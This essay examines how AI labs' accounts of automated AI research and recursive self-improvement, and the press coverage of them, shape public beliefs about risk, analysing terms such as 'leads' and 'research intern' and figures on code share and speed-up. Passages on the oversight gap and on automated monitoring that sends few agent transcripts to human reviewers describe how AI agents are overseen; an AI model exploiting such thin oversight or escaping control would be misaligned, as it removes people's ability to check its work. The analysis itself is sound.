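# How AI companies' accounts of self-improving AI shape what the public and policymakers believe about risk

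## What labs publish about automated AI research, and how it reaches readers

In June 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defined recursive self-improvement (RSI) in *When AI builds itself* as "an AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor." It immediately added, "We are not there yet." Anthropic called RSI "not inevitable" but warned that it might still arrive before most institutions are ready.

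AI systems already do part of the work of designing, building, training and testing AI systems, which is called automated AI research. Leading AI companies, or labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do a growing share of their research this way, and they hold most of the evidence about it. Outsiders rely on what the labs publish, and many get it only secondhand, from journalists or, more recently, chatbots. Public beliefs about self-improving AI and its dangers therefore depend to an unusual degree on the wording of these accounts.

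### From Good's argument to dated targets

The idea of self-improving AI predates the AI labs. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention anyone need ever make, and also thought that human survival depended on building one early.

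Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably". He argued that each machine could improve on the last, but not by how much or how quickly. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first improvement, but if each round adds ten per cent to the total so far, growth continues without limit. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) names limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into organisations as factors that could weaken this feedback loop, though it finds at least some speed-up plausible.

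Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). It also links him to the idea of a "seed AI", a starter system that sets off an intelligence explosion. People at the labs have since predicted when AI will automate AI research. In autumn 2025, The Information reported, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki predicted AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, announced that the company had met the intern goal. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave odds of 60% or more that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028.

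In November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, named recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes the approach as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve the next ones. Google and Anthropic probably mean different things by the term, but a reader who applies Anthropic's definition to that interview will conclude that by November Google had what Anthropic lacked in June. Some labs count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models as RSI, while others count only a fully autonomous process, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer.

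### Three claims under one name

A sentence about "AI building AI" can carry any of these:

1. AI helps researchers. People at the lab hand it code to write, experiments to run and crashes to diagnose.
2. AI speeds up progress. The next model arrives sooner, or comes out better, than it would have without AI's help.
3. AI builds its successor without people.

AI can make one part of a research project much faster without speeding up the whole project much. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them and analysing the results. Suppose coding takes up 40 days of a 100-day project, and AI makes coding ten times faster. The project now takes 64 days, which is about 1.6 times faster. Even instant coding would only bring it down to 60 days. By Amdahl's law, the overall speed-up is 1/((1 − p) + p/s), where p is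 the share of the original time spent on the work that was sped up and s is how many times faster that work became. Anthropic reports this kind of limit, with human review becoming a bottleneck once Claude was producing much more code. OpenAI likewise cautioned that the overall pace of progress would probably not match its counts of code and experiments.

Speed doesn't require autonomy. A lab could move twice as fast with people still choosing every research direction. An AI that built its successor entirely alone might still be slow because it would have to wait for computing power, which sets the overall pace in Anthropic's own scenario for full recursive self-improvement.

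From August to October 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, studied internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Globaia's summary, METR thought that on well-specified tasks Anthropic's models were probably getting better at roughly double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty. But the AI was mostly helping human researchers. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

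Writers merge these claims as readily as readers do. Anthropic reported signs of "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself" in a research agenda for its in-house institute. That is a claim about speed, but Axios called the process recursive self-improvement (RSI) and opened its story with AI "building itself". Salvaggio, a sceptic, ties RSI to AI's growing capacity to produce code without human supervision, which is only one stage of the work. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that a kind of RSI has been going on for years, because researchers use each generation of models to write code for the next.

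None of them is misusing the term, since it has no agreed definition. But a reader may hear from one source that RSI is under way, meaning that AI is helping researchers, and from another that RSI could end human control, meaning that AI would improve itself autonomously. The reader may then conclude that a process that could end human control is already under way, which neither source said.

None of the three claims covers the oversight gap, which may matter most for risk. Chan and colleagues use this term for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. More automation can widen the gap, because AI produces more code than people can check. It can also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and researchers with less routine coding to do have more time for checking. The share of code that AI writes is therefore weak evidence of either danger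 or safety.

### What the labs publish, and for whom

Officially, the labs write their website posts for the general public. OpenAI argued in September that people everywhere need to understand where frontier AI is heading if they are to have a say in it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from the same month, starts from the premise that the public needs more information while the world considers slowing AI down. It offers measurements of how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the lab allocates its computing power. Other labs are an audience too. OpenAI hopes its posts will help make disclosure the norm, and Anthropic closed its June post by inviting policymakers, researchers, civil society and rival companies to talk.

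Safety reports go to specialists. Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months, and the one from August 2026 is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Labs also release a technical document, usually called a "system card", with each major model. These documents often contain details that the labs' posts leave out. To learn how Anthropic surveyed its staff about productivity, for instance, a reader of the June post has to follow a footnote to section 2.3.5 of a system card.

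Companies write policy papers for policymakers. In its "frontier policy blueprint", OpenAI argued that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward RSI. Securities filings are for investors, who can sue over material misstatements, so lawyers review the wording carefully. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to list on the stock market in November 2026, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors were therefore another audience for everything the company published about accelerating research.

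Interviews are the least formal of these channels. Anthropic showed its institute's research agenda to Axios before publishing it, and Clark gave his 60% figure in the conversation about it. He called it "my prediction", but a reader could easily mistake it for Anthropic's official position.

### From the lab's data to the reader

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been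 more informative than "less than two".

Both phrases are true of 1.97, but someone who read only the public sentence could just as well have pictured 1.3. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) relayed the public wording quite faithfully, but because that wording left out the figure, Benzinga's readers were no better informed than Anthropic's.

A lab can also withhold evidence from an outside review while letting the reviewer publish its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers have to take a good part of them on trust. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"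 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Next comes the news story. The Associated Press covered METR's assessment on the day it came out, and the summary line in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) has Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. That line drops the restriction to well-specified tasks. It drops the range from 1.3 to 3 as well, and replaces a baseline that ran from March 2024 to October 2025 with "a year ago". Any one of these cuts is reasonable in a line of that length. Together they turn an uncertain estimate about certain kinds of task into a plain fact about a company. (Choosing among true figures has a similar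 effect: The Decoder led its coverage of the June post with over 90% of Anthropic's code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* with 80%, and Anthropic had given both.)

Some readers learn about a lab's research from an AI-written news summary that closely follows the company's own description. On 18 November OpenAI published a follow-up to its September post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), with the subtitle "The jagged frontier". Techkoll's *OpenAI publicerar egna mätningar av hur kodningsagenter påverkar AI-forskningen* (2026) appeared on a Swedish news site an hour after midnight, labelled as written by an AI and reviewed by a named person. The article notes that the measurements are OpenAI's own, but its main sentence about the post is nearly a Swedish translation of the one-line description OpenAI wrote for search engines. It makes the same three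 points in the same order and gives no figures.

When a chatbot fetches an article for a reader, it may also receive sponsored content. TIME's site has a version of Booth's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026) for AI agents, which begins with a long block of sponsored facts about the Project Management Institute before any reporting on AI. This block could affect how a chatbot summarizes the lab's data for the reader, but how much is an open question.

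Finally the reader fills in whatever "intern" or "self-improvement" already meant to them.

### Framing, and how much it moves people

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how information is presented. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration in *Science* in 1981. They asked participants to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people unless the government acted. Participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. A separate group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group took the certain option,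 although 400 deaths out of 600 is the same outcome as 200 people saved. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with dozens of samples in 2014, for a replication project called Many Labs, and found an effect roughly half the original size.

This is equivalency framing: stating one fact in two logically equal ways. Anthropic announced in September that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, as ABC News reported. It could equally have announced that Claude does not lead 74%. (That people do the other 74% unaided would be a new claim, and probably a false one.)

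Reporters usually choose which facts to put first, though, rather than how to word the same fact. This is called emphasis framing. In Robert Entman's standard account from 1993, framing means selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame or what to do about it.

News headlines framed OpenAI's September post in several ways. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* presents the research intern as a step toward autonomy, while Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* focuses on the company meeting a target. The full headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* adds "to carry out menial tasks". OpenAI had described work that would take a skilled researcher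 a few days, so "menial" distorts the news rather than just changing the emphasis, and makes it sound smaller than it was.

The disease problem makes framing look more powerful than it usually is in politics. In their meta-analysis *Real, but Limited*, Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner pooled more than a hundred experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and negligible effects on behaviour. By the usual convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation, so the average reader of one version would score higher than roughly 69% of the readers of the other. A shift of that size is visible across a population but doesn't help much in predicting what one person will think.

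It is less clear how long framing effects last. In a 2011 experiment, Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese could still detect the effect of a single news frame after two weeks, most clearly among people with a moderate knowledge of politics. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2010 that when opposing messages arrive days or weeks apart, most people give the latest one the most weight, because the effect of the earlier one has faded. So a single headline about self-improving AI probably won't shape anyone's opinion for long. But the labs publish new accounts every few months, and many readers lack the firm opinions about RSI that would make a frame less effective.

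## Technical definitions and the everyday meanings readers give them

Several of the labs' terms for automated AI research, such as "leads" and "intern", are everyday words with narrow technical definitions, so readers can misunderstand them without noticing. Climate scientists have long had the same problem. In *Physics Today* in 2011, Richard Somerville and Susan Joy Hassol listed terms that mean one thing to scientists and another to the public. "Positive feedback" means a self-reinforcing cycle to a climate scientist and praise to nearly everyone else. People new to the term "radiative forcing" know that they don't understand it, but they have no reason to suspect that they have misunderstood "positive feedback".

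### Claude "leads" 26% of the work

The word "leads" in Anthropic's September announcement comes from a scale by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Three months earlier, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) had proposed a list of more than sixty tasks that make up research at an AI lab. Its model was O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation, but whose descriptions of computer research are too vague to track AI's part in it. Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5, according to how far it thought current AI automated the task:

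| Level | Name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
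| 4 | Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the results |
| 5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

In everyday English, whoever leads a project usually sets its direction and is responsible for the result. At level 4, people still do both. "Lead" also has a weaker sense. A manager might say that a junior colleague is leading on the quarterly report when she writes most of it and the manager signs it off. Epoch AI's definition fits this weaker sense well, but a reader who sees only the verb can't tell which sense is meant.

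*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic listed its researchers' tasks so that it could apply the scale. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then examined how each kind of task was done and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

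Claude therefore graded its own share of the work. Epoch AI had called even its own ratings "quite subjective", and replacing the human raters with a model may make the ratings more consistent but no less subjective. The records may also bias the grades. Agents log nearly everything they do, while a researcher who solves a problem on a walk may leave no record of it, so a grader working from documents could overestimate the AI's share. Outsiders may soon be able to check, since Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data and have them monitor measures like this one.

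By this method, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at level 3 or above. Roughly two thirds was at level 3, where people still make the decisions and AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. No area that Anthropic measured reached level 5.

The figure did rise from 1% to 26% in half a year, but it counts only tasks that have reached level 4, and a threshold like this can make steady change look sudden. If many tasks improve gradually and move from level 3 to level 4 in the same few months, the figure jumps.

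The figure also depends on how much each task counts. Suppose a team has 100 tasks and Claude leads 26 of them. If those 26 would each take a person one hour and the other 74 would each take eight, Claude leads 26% of the tasks but only about 4% of the hours. If the lengths are swapped, it leads about 74% of the hours. Readers of the news had little chance of noticing the difference. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* gives the 26% as a share of "measured work" and, in the next paragraph, the 90% as a share of "tasks".

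### What happened to the quotation marks

Engadget's headline, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), put "leads" in quotation marks, marking it as Anthropic's word. A Reuters story from the same day ran on the website of KSL, a Utah broadcaster, under the headline *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, with no quotation marks around "leads".

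Reuters put them back in the first sentence of the article. It also reported that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part of the work and that the scale was Epoch AI's, but it didn't explain what level 4 involves. Someone who read the whole story would have learned that people still had a part in the work, but not what that part was.

IT之家 followed the same pattern in Chinese, using quotation marks in the article but not in the headline. Its verb, *zhǔdǎo*, can suggest dominating as well as leading. The article explains level 4 as one at which people are responsible only for supervision. In Epoch AI's description, people also correct the AI's course and approve what it produces, and approval matters most to someone wondering who is in charge.

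Quotation marks are a weak remedy. They show that the word is Anthropic's, but a reader might take them for sarcasm, and they don't supply the definition. The EconoTimes headline is better. "Rated" shows that somebody applied a scale, and "None Fully Autonomous" rules out the most alarming misreading. The headline has twelve words, two fewer than the one on KSL's site, so lack of space doesn't explain the difference.

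"Supervise" also has an everyday meaning, which may make the reassuring half of the definition misleading. Most people picture a supervisor who can see what the staff are doing. According to KSL's story, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Automated systems screen their actions. IT之家 reports that a second layer of monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to a human reviewer. Researchers also review the work they have asked for, so human oversight extends beyond those 50 transcripts, but it is still far from the direct observation most people picture.

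### Leading the tasks and doing without people

A reader could also take 26% as the distance covered so far, with full automation at 100%. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) instead defines full automation by a thought experiment in which the leading AI company fires all its technical staff. If its progress on the relevant benchmarks slows by less than 25%, its research was fully automated. A much weaker milestone, which Cotra calls "adequacy", requires only that the machines make some progress by themselves, however slow. In every major sector of the economy so far, removing all the people would stop production entirely.

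A lab could reach level 4 on Epoch AI's scale for every task and still fail Cotra's weaker test. Claude would "lead" 100% of the research, but the company couldn't run for a day without staff to make the requests and approve the results. The lab might also pass if the approvals had become a formality, and the scale can't distinguish the two cases. Cotra adds that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the forecast.

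Leading a task is also different from coming up with the idea for it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which AI agents try to discover a new training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they have never seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best of them achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. This is an early result based on a comparison with a single paper. It was published three weeks after Anthropic's 26% figure, and the two can easily both be right, because an AI can do most of the work on many tasks that a researcher has chosen and still be poor at finding a new method without a researcher's help.

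### OpenAI's "research intern"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the goal of an "automated AI research intern" on X in October 2025. He said it would use hundreds of thousands of the chips that train and run AI, and admitted that OpenAI might "totally fail". His post included no test of whether OpenAI had met the goal.

In a post of 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of a research intern, and then immediately defined the term as a system able to handle "well-defined research tasks under human direction", among them some that would take an experienced person several days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction people may give it. By OpenAI's own count, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. None of this makes the announcement false, but a reader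 can learn little about how good the system is from knowing that it meets the definition.

Readers will probably interpret "research intern" by thinking of interns they have known. In most offices, an intern is someone young and temporary who gets the chores. TechRadar's headline seems to draw on this meaning, since it refers to "menial tasks" while its own summary quotes OpenAI's phrase "well-defined research tasks". *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) begins with a joke about an intern that doesn't need coffee breaks, then gives OpenAI's definition. At an AI lab, though, a research intern is typically a doctoral student, and many leave with a published paper. People in the field may therefore expect too much of OpenAI's system, which is given tasks that somebody has already defined, whereas a good doctoral intern helps to work out the research question.

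Neither picture conveys the scale. The word "intern" suggests one person, but by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was running about three agent-workdays for every human workday, which is closer to a second workforce.

The word "intern" also makes the next step, from intern to researcher, sound routine. OpenAI has set a date of March 2028 for that step. A person who does assigned research well usually learns to choose good research too within a few years, and calling an AI system an intern implies that it will too. Whether AI systems will do so is one of the main disagreements among experts on automated AI research.

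In a post intended to inform public debate, OpenAI wrote of "rapid RSI", "aligned RSI" and "full RSI" without ever spelling out recursive self-improvement. It did spell out reinforcement learning, a training method, before shortening it to RL. Many office workers already know RSI as repetitive strain injury. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, noted the day the post appeared that OpenAI "doesn't even bother to expand the acronym", and suggested that RSI was the company's "new AGI".

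Readers who don't understand the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) can look it up, but what they learn depends on where they look. Two days after OpenAI's post, Fortune (2026) explained that some people hope RSI could produce a breakthrough in AI safety, while many safety experts fear an "intelligence explosion" that people could not control. The phrase "full RSI" also implies that there is a partial kind, and the post doesn't make clear whether OpenAI thinks it already has partial RSI.

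### Experiments on wording

Critics of AI companies have long objected to anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as if they had human abilities. They assume this language changes what readers believe. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with American adults in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages drawn from published articles, and then answered questions again. The analysis included the 815 participants who passed a reading test.

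Two of the four main packets were about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and two were about recommendation systems like those of Netflix and Amazon. The researchers edited one packet in each pair to use anthropomorphic language and the other to avoid it, and kept the content the same. In one version, for example, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

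Hou and colleagues compared the two styles on thirteen outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of AI, and whether AI will replace doctors and teachers. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another does. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect. With both technologies pooled, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve outcomes and was inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers.

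A fifth packet, "Doomsday", warned of severe risks from AI and in one passage compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. After reading it, 97 participants took a markedly worse view of AI's impact on society. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if the packet had changed their views than if it had not. Participants also had less confidence in safety testing, for which this ratio, called the Bayes factor, was about 37. This result is a little less certain because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, and the Doomsday packet had no comparison group. The comparisons between styles don't have this weakness, since both groups answered the same questions.

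The outcome most relevant to claims about self-improving AI is people's opinions about losing control of AI, where the evidence is thinner. The pooled result favoured no effect of style. The result for language models alone was inconclusive, and even the Doomsday packet produced no clear change. These opinions may be harder to change, or the questions may have been too coarse to detect a change. The researchers caution that a single session can't rule out a slow effect from years of reading about AI that thinks and decides.

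The experiment is good evidence that a few human-sounding verbs don't frighten or seduce readers. It is weaker evidence about how readers understand "leads", because Hou and colleagues took care to change the style without changing the facts, and a reader who thinks that Claude directs a quarter of Anthropic's research has got a fact wrong. Participants also had pages of explanation, so they didn't have to rely on a single word.

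Changing a system's name seems to matter more than changing the verbs used to describe it. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022), Markus Langer and colleagues ran two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, that used different names for systems that make decisions about people, such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". The name affected how complex participants thought a system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. Like someone who sees a headline, these participants had much less information than the readers of Hou's packets.

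The closest parallel to "leads" comes from the names of driver-assistance systems in cars. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five of these systems, telling them a system's name but not who made it. All five required the driver to keep watching the road. When asked about "Autopilot", 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other names, such as "Driving Assistant Plus" and "ProPilot Assist". Some drivers must have recognised "Autopilot" as Tesla's product and thought of what they had heard about it, so the name alone may not explain the whole gap. But the survey did measure the kind of mistake discussed here, a wrong belief about how much a person still has to do.

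### Whether the words mislead

"Builds itself" is the most misleading of the three phrases if it describes the present, because it implies that people aren't doing any of the building. Anthropic used the phrase in the title of its June post, "When AI builds itself", to describe a possible future, and explicitly said that future hadn't arrived. Its September post is less careful. Near the top, Anthropic wrote that AI systems are "increasingly being used to build the next version of themselves", which leaves room for the people using them. But a few lines later, it offered to measure how far AI is building its next version "as opposed to being built by humans". That contrast is wrong because people and AI build the model together at levels 3 and 4 of Anthropic's own index, which cover more than 90% of the work.

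"Leads" is a milder case. It correctly suggests that the AI does most of the work, but it misleads readers about who has authority. "Intern" fairly describes a relationship in which people assign and check the work, but gives a poor idea of how large and expensive the system is. It is also the only one of the three terms likely to make some readers less worried than the facts warrant. This ranking is a judgement based on the definitions and related evidence. The experiments above didn't test any of these phrases, but a simple survey could do so by showing people the headline and asking who approves the work.

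There is still a good case for familiar words. In *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020), Hillary Shulman and colleagues had 650 people read short passages about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue, written either in plain language or with many technical terms. The jargon made the passages harder to process, and people who found them harder felt less interested in science and less able to understand it. Defining the terms didn't solve the problem. If Anthropic had announced that 26% of its research was at "AL4", nobody would have thought Claude was in charge, but few people outside the field would have read on.

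Shulman and colleagues measured how people felt about what they read, though, not whether they understood it correctly. "Leads" is attractive because it feels clear, but it can still mislead readers. Familiar words can also be accurate. "Claude does most of the work on a quarter of our research, and people approve it" contains no jargon and makes clear who is in charge.

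## How measures of activity are read as measures of progress

Most of the figures in the labs' accounts measure activity, such as lines of code written or hours of agent use. Readers usually want to know how fast AI capability is improving, and they can easily mistake measures of activity for measures of progress. More code and more experiments should help a lab build better models sooner, but how much they help depends on factors these figures don't capture.

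The labs know this, and they attach caveats to most of the figures.

| Lab and month | Figure | What the lab measured | Its own caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Over 80% of code | Lines merged into its codebase in May 2026 that it could attribute to Claude | Attribution has gaps, so the true share may be higher |
| Anthropic, June | 8 times the code | Lines merged per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, against 2024 | "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" |
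| Anthropic, June | 4 times the output | Median estimate by 130 research staff of their own output with the model Mythos Preview, against no AI | The true figure was probably somewhat lower |
| Anthropic, June | 52-fold speed-up | How much faster Claude made a small training program run | Not a real-world training speed-up |
| OpenAI, September | 3.1 agent-workdays | Hours that agents ran, in eight-hour days, per workday of human labour | Overall progress probably won't keep pace |
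| OpenAI, November | 46% of tasks | Delegated tasks of two to four human hours that agents finished unaided | Performance is uneven across kinds of work |

### Counting code

Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to 80%. A reader could easily take this to mean that people have handed over four fifths of their work, but the share doesn't show whether they write less code than they used to, because the total has grown so much. Engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2024, so the fifth that Anthropic couldn't attribute to Claude may have come to as much as 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. People at Anthropic probably do write less code now, since some of that fifth is auto-generated and one employee reported having written no code for about five months.

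A smaller problem with the eightfold figure is that Anthropic gave it two baselines. In the introduction to its June post, Anthropic wrote that its engineers ship eight times as much code as they did "from 2021-2025", but in the body it made the comparison with 2024. Output per engineer stayed flat through 2024 and climbed during 2025, so the 2021-2025 average is higher than the 2024 level and the multiple should be lower. If output in 2025 averaged twice the old level, the five-year comparison would give a multiple of about 6.7. Tom's Hardware quoted the version from the introduction.

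Lines of code also differ in value. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic offers this as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have been done. The fixes are a real benefit, but they are worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time, because it had never been willing to spend that time on them.

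### From faster coding to faster research

Someone who wants a single number for the pace of research might put the 80% and the 8 into Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup as 1/((1 − p) + p/s) when a share p of the work becomes s times faster. If 80% of the work becomes 8 times faster, the overall speedup is 1/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 3.3 times. If only 50% does, it is 1/(0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8 times.

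These inputs are illustrative, as Anthropic published neither of the two that the formula needs. The 80% is a share of lines of code, while p is the share of researchers' time that coding used to take. Lowering p from 0.8 to 0.5 removes nearly half of the speed-up.

The eightfold increase in code doesn't measure s, the speedup of coding in Amdahl's law, either. The law assumes that each project needs as much code as it did before. If coding took half of a team's time and then became instant, the team would finish projects twice as fast and so write twice as much code. It could write more than that only by changing what a project consists of. Eight times the code means that projects have changed in this way, with engineers now writing code where they would once have thought for longer or written nothing.

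Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the eightfold rise in code implies for research output if the mix of code and other work can change. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions. The simplest version of the model multiplies two inputs, code and everything else a researcher does, each raised to the power of its share of the researcher's time. If coding took half the time and nothing else got faster, output per researcher would rise by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

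This estimate barely depends on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers would have moved time away from coding, so to produce eight times the code, they would have needed AI to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. That frees enough time for other work that the estimate is still 2.75. If code is a good replacement, researchers would have moved time into coding, so AI need only have made each hour about five times as productive, and the estimate is 2.9.

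Wordy code would make more difference. METR had found that developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes a middle value, assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and gets a researcher speed-up of about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's central guess is 2.5.

Faster researchers still have to wait for computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses a rough formula that raises the speed-up in labour to the power of 0.55. By that formula, a 2.8-fold speed-up in labour makes research and development as a whole about 1.8 times as fast, so eight times as much code may mean a little under twice the pace of progress. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that it was "well short of" a lasting doubling caused by AI. Kwa didn't find the result comforting. By the same formula, the pace doubles only once researchers are about 3.5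 times as productive, and Kwa thinks that would basically require AI to automate more than 90% of coding.

### Asking the researchers

Lines of code can't measure quality, so Anthropic also surveyed its staff. In the survey that produced the median of 4, it told them to consider only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That should have excluded work like the 800 fixes, but staff could still interpret "output" in different ways.

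In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research sets out a demanding interpretation of a fourfold productivity gain. It would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. An employee who finished four times as many scripts in a week might honestly have reported a fourfold gain without meaning that all their work had sped up this much.

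People can also misjudge their own speed. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

That trial is now a poor guide to whether AI helps. The developers were using early-2025 models, and Kwa attributes part of the gap to their inexperience with AI, which wouldn't apply to Anthropic's staff. METR tried again later that year and included the newer data in its February progress report (METR 2026). The developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range of 38% less to 9% more. But by then many developers didn't want to work without AI, and some held back the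 tasks for which they most wanted it. The new estimate therefore probably understates the speedup, and METR concluded that it needed a different study design.

Of the 2025 trial's findings, the one about self-reports still holds. Developers who had done the work themselves, while being timed, were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. When METR (2026) introduced its own survey in May, it still called surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, and warned that respondents have trouble with complicated questions about quantities. METR (2026) had been harsher about an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, finding that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

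Anthropic cites METR's research in a footnote as a reason to think that 4 is too high. The error was large in the one case that somebody checked, so "somewhat lower" is a mild description.

### Hours that agents run

OpenAI got its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays by adding up the time its agents were running, converting it into eight-hour days and comparing it with the hours its research staff worked. An agent left running day and night counts as three workdays every 24 hours, so OpenAI would come close to 3.1 if each researcher kept one agent running all the time. If a new model did the same work in half the time, the figure would fall to 1.55 even though the agents had improved.

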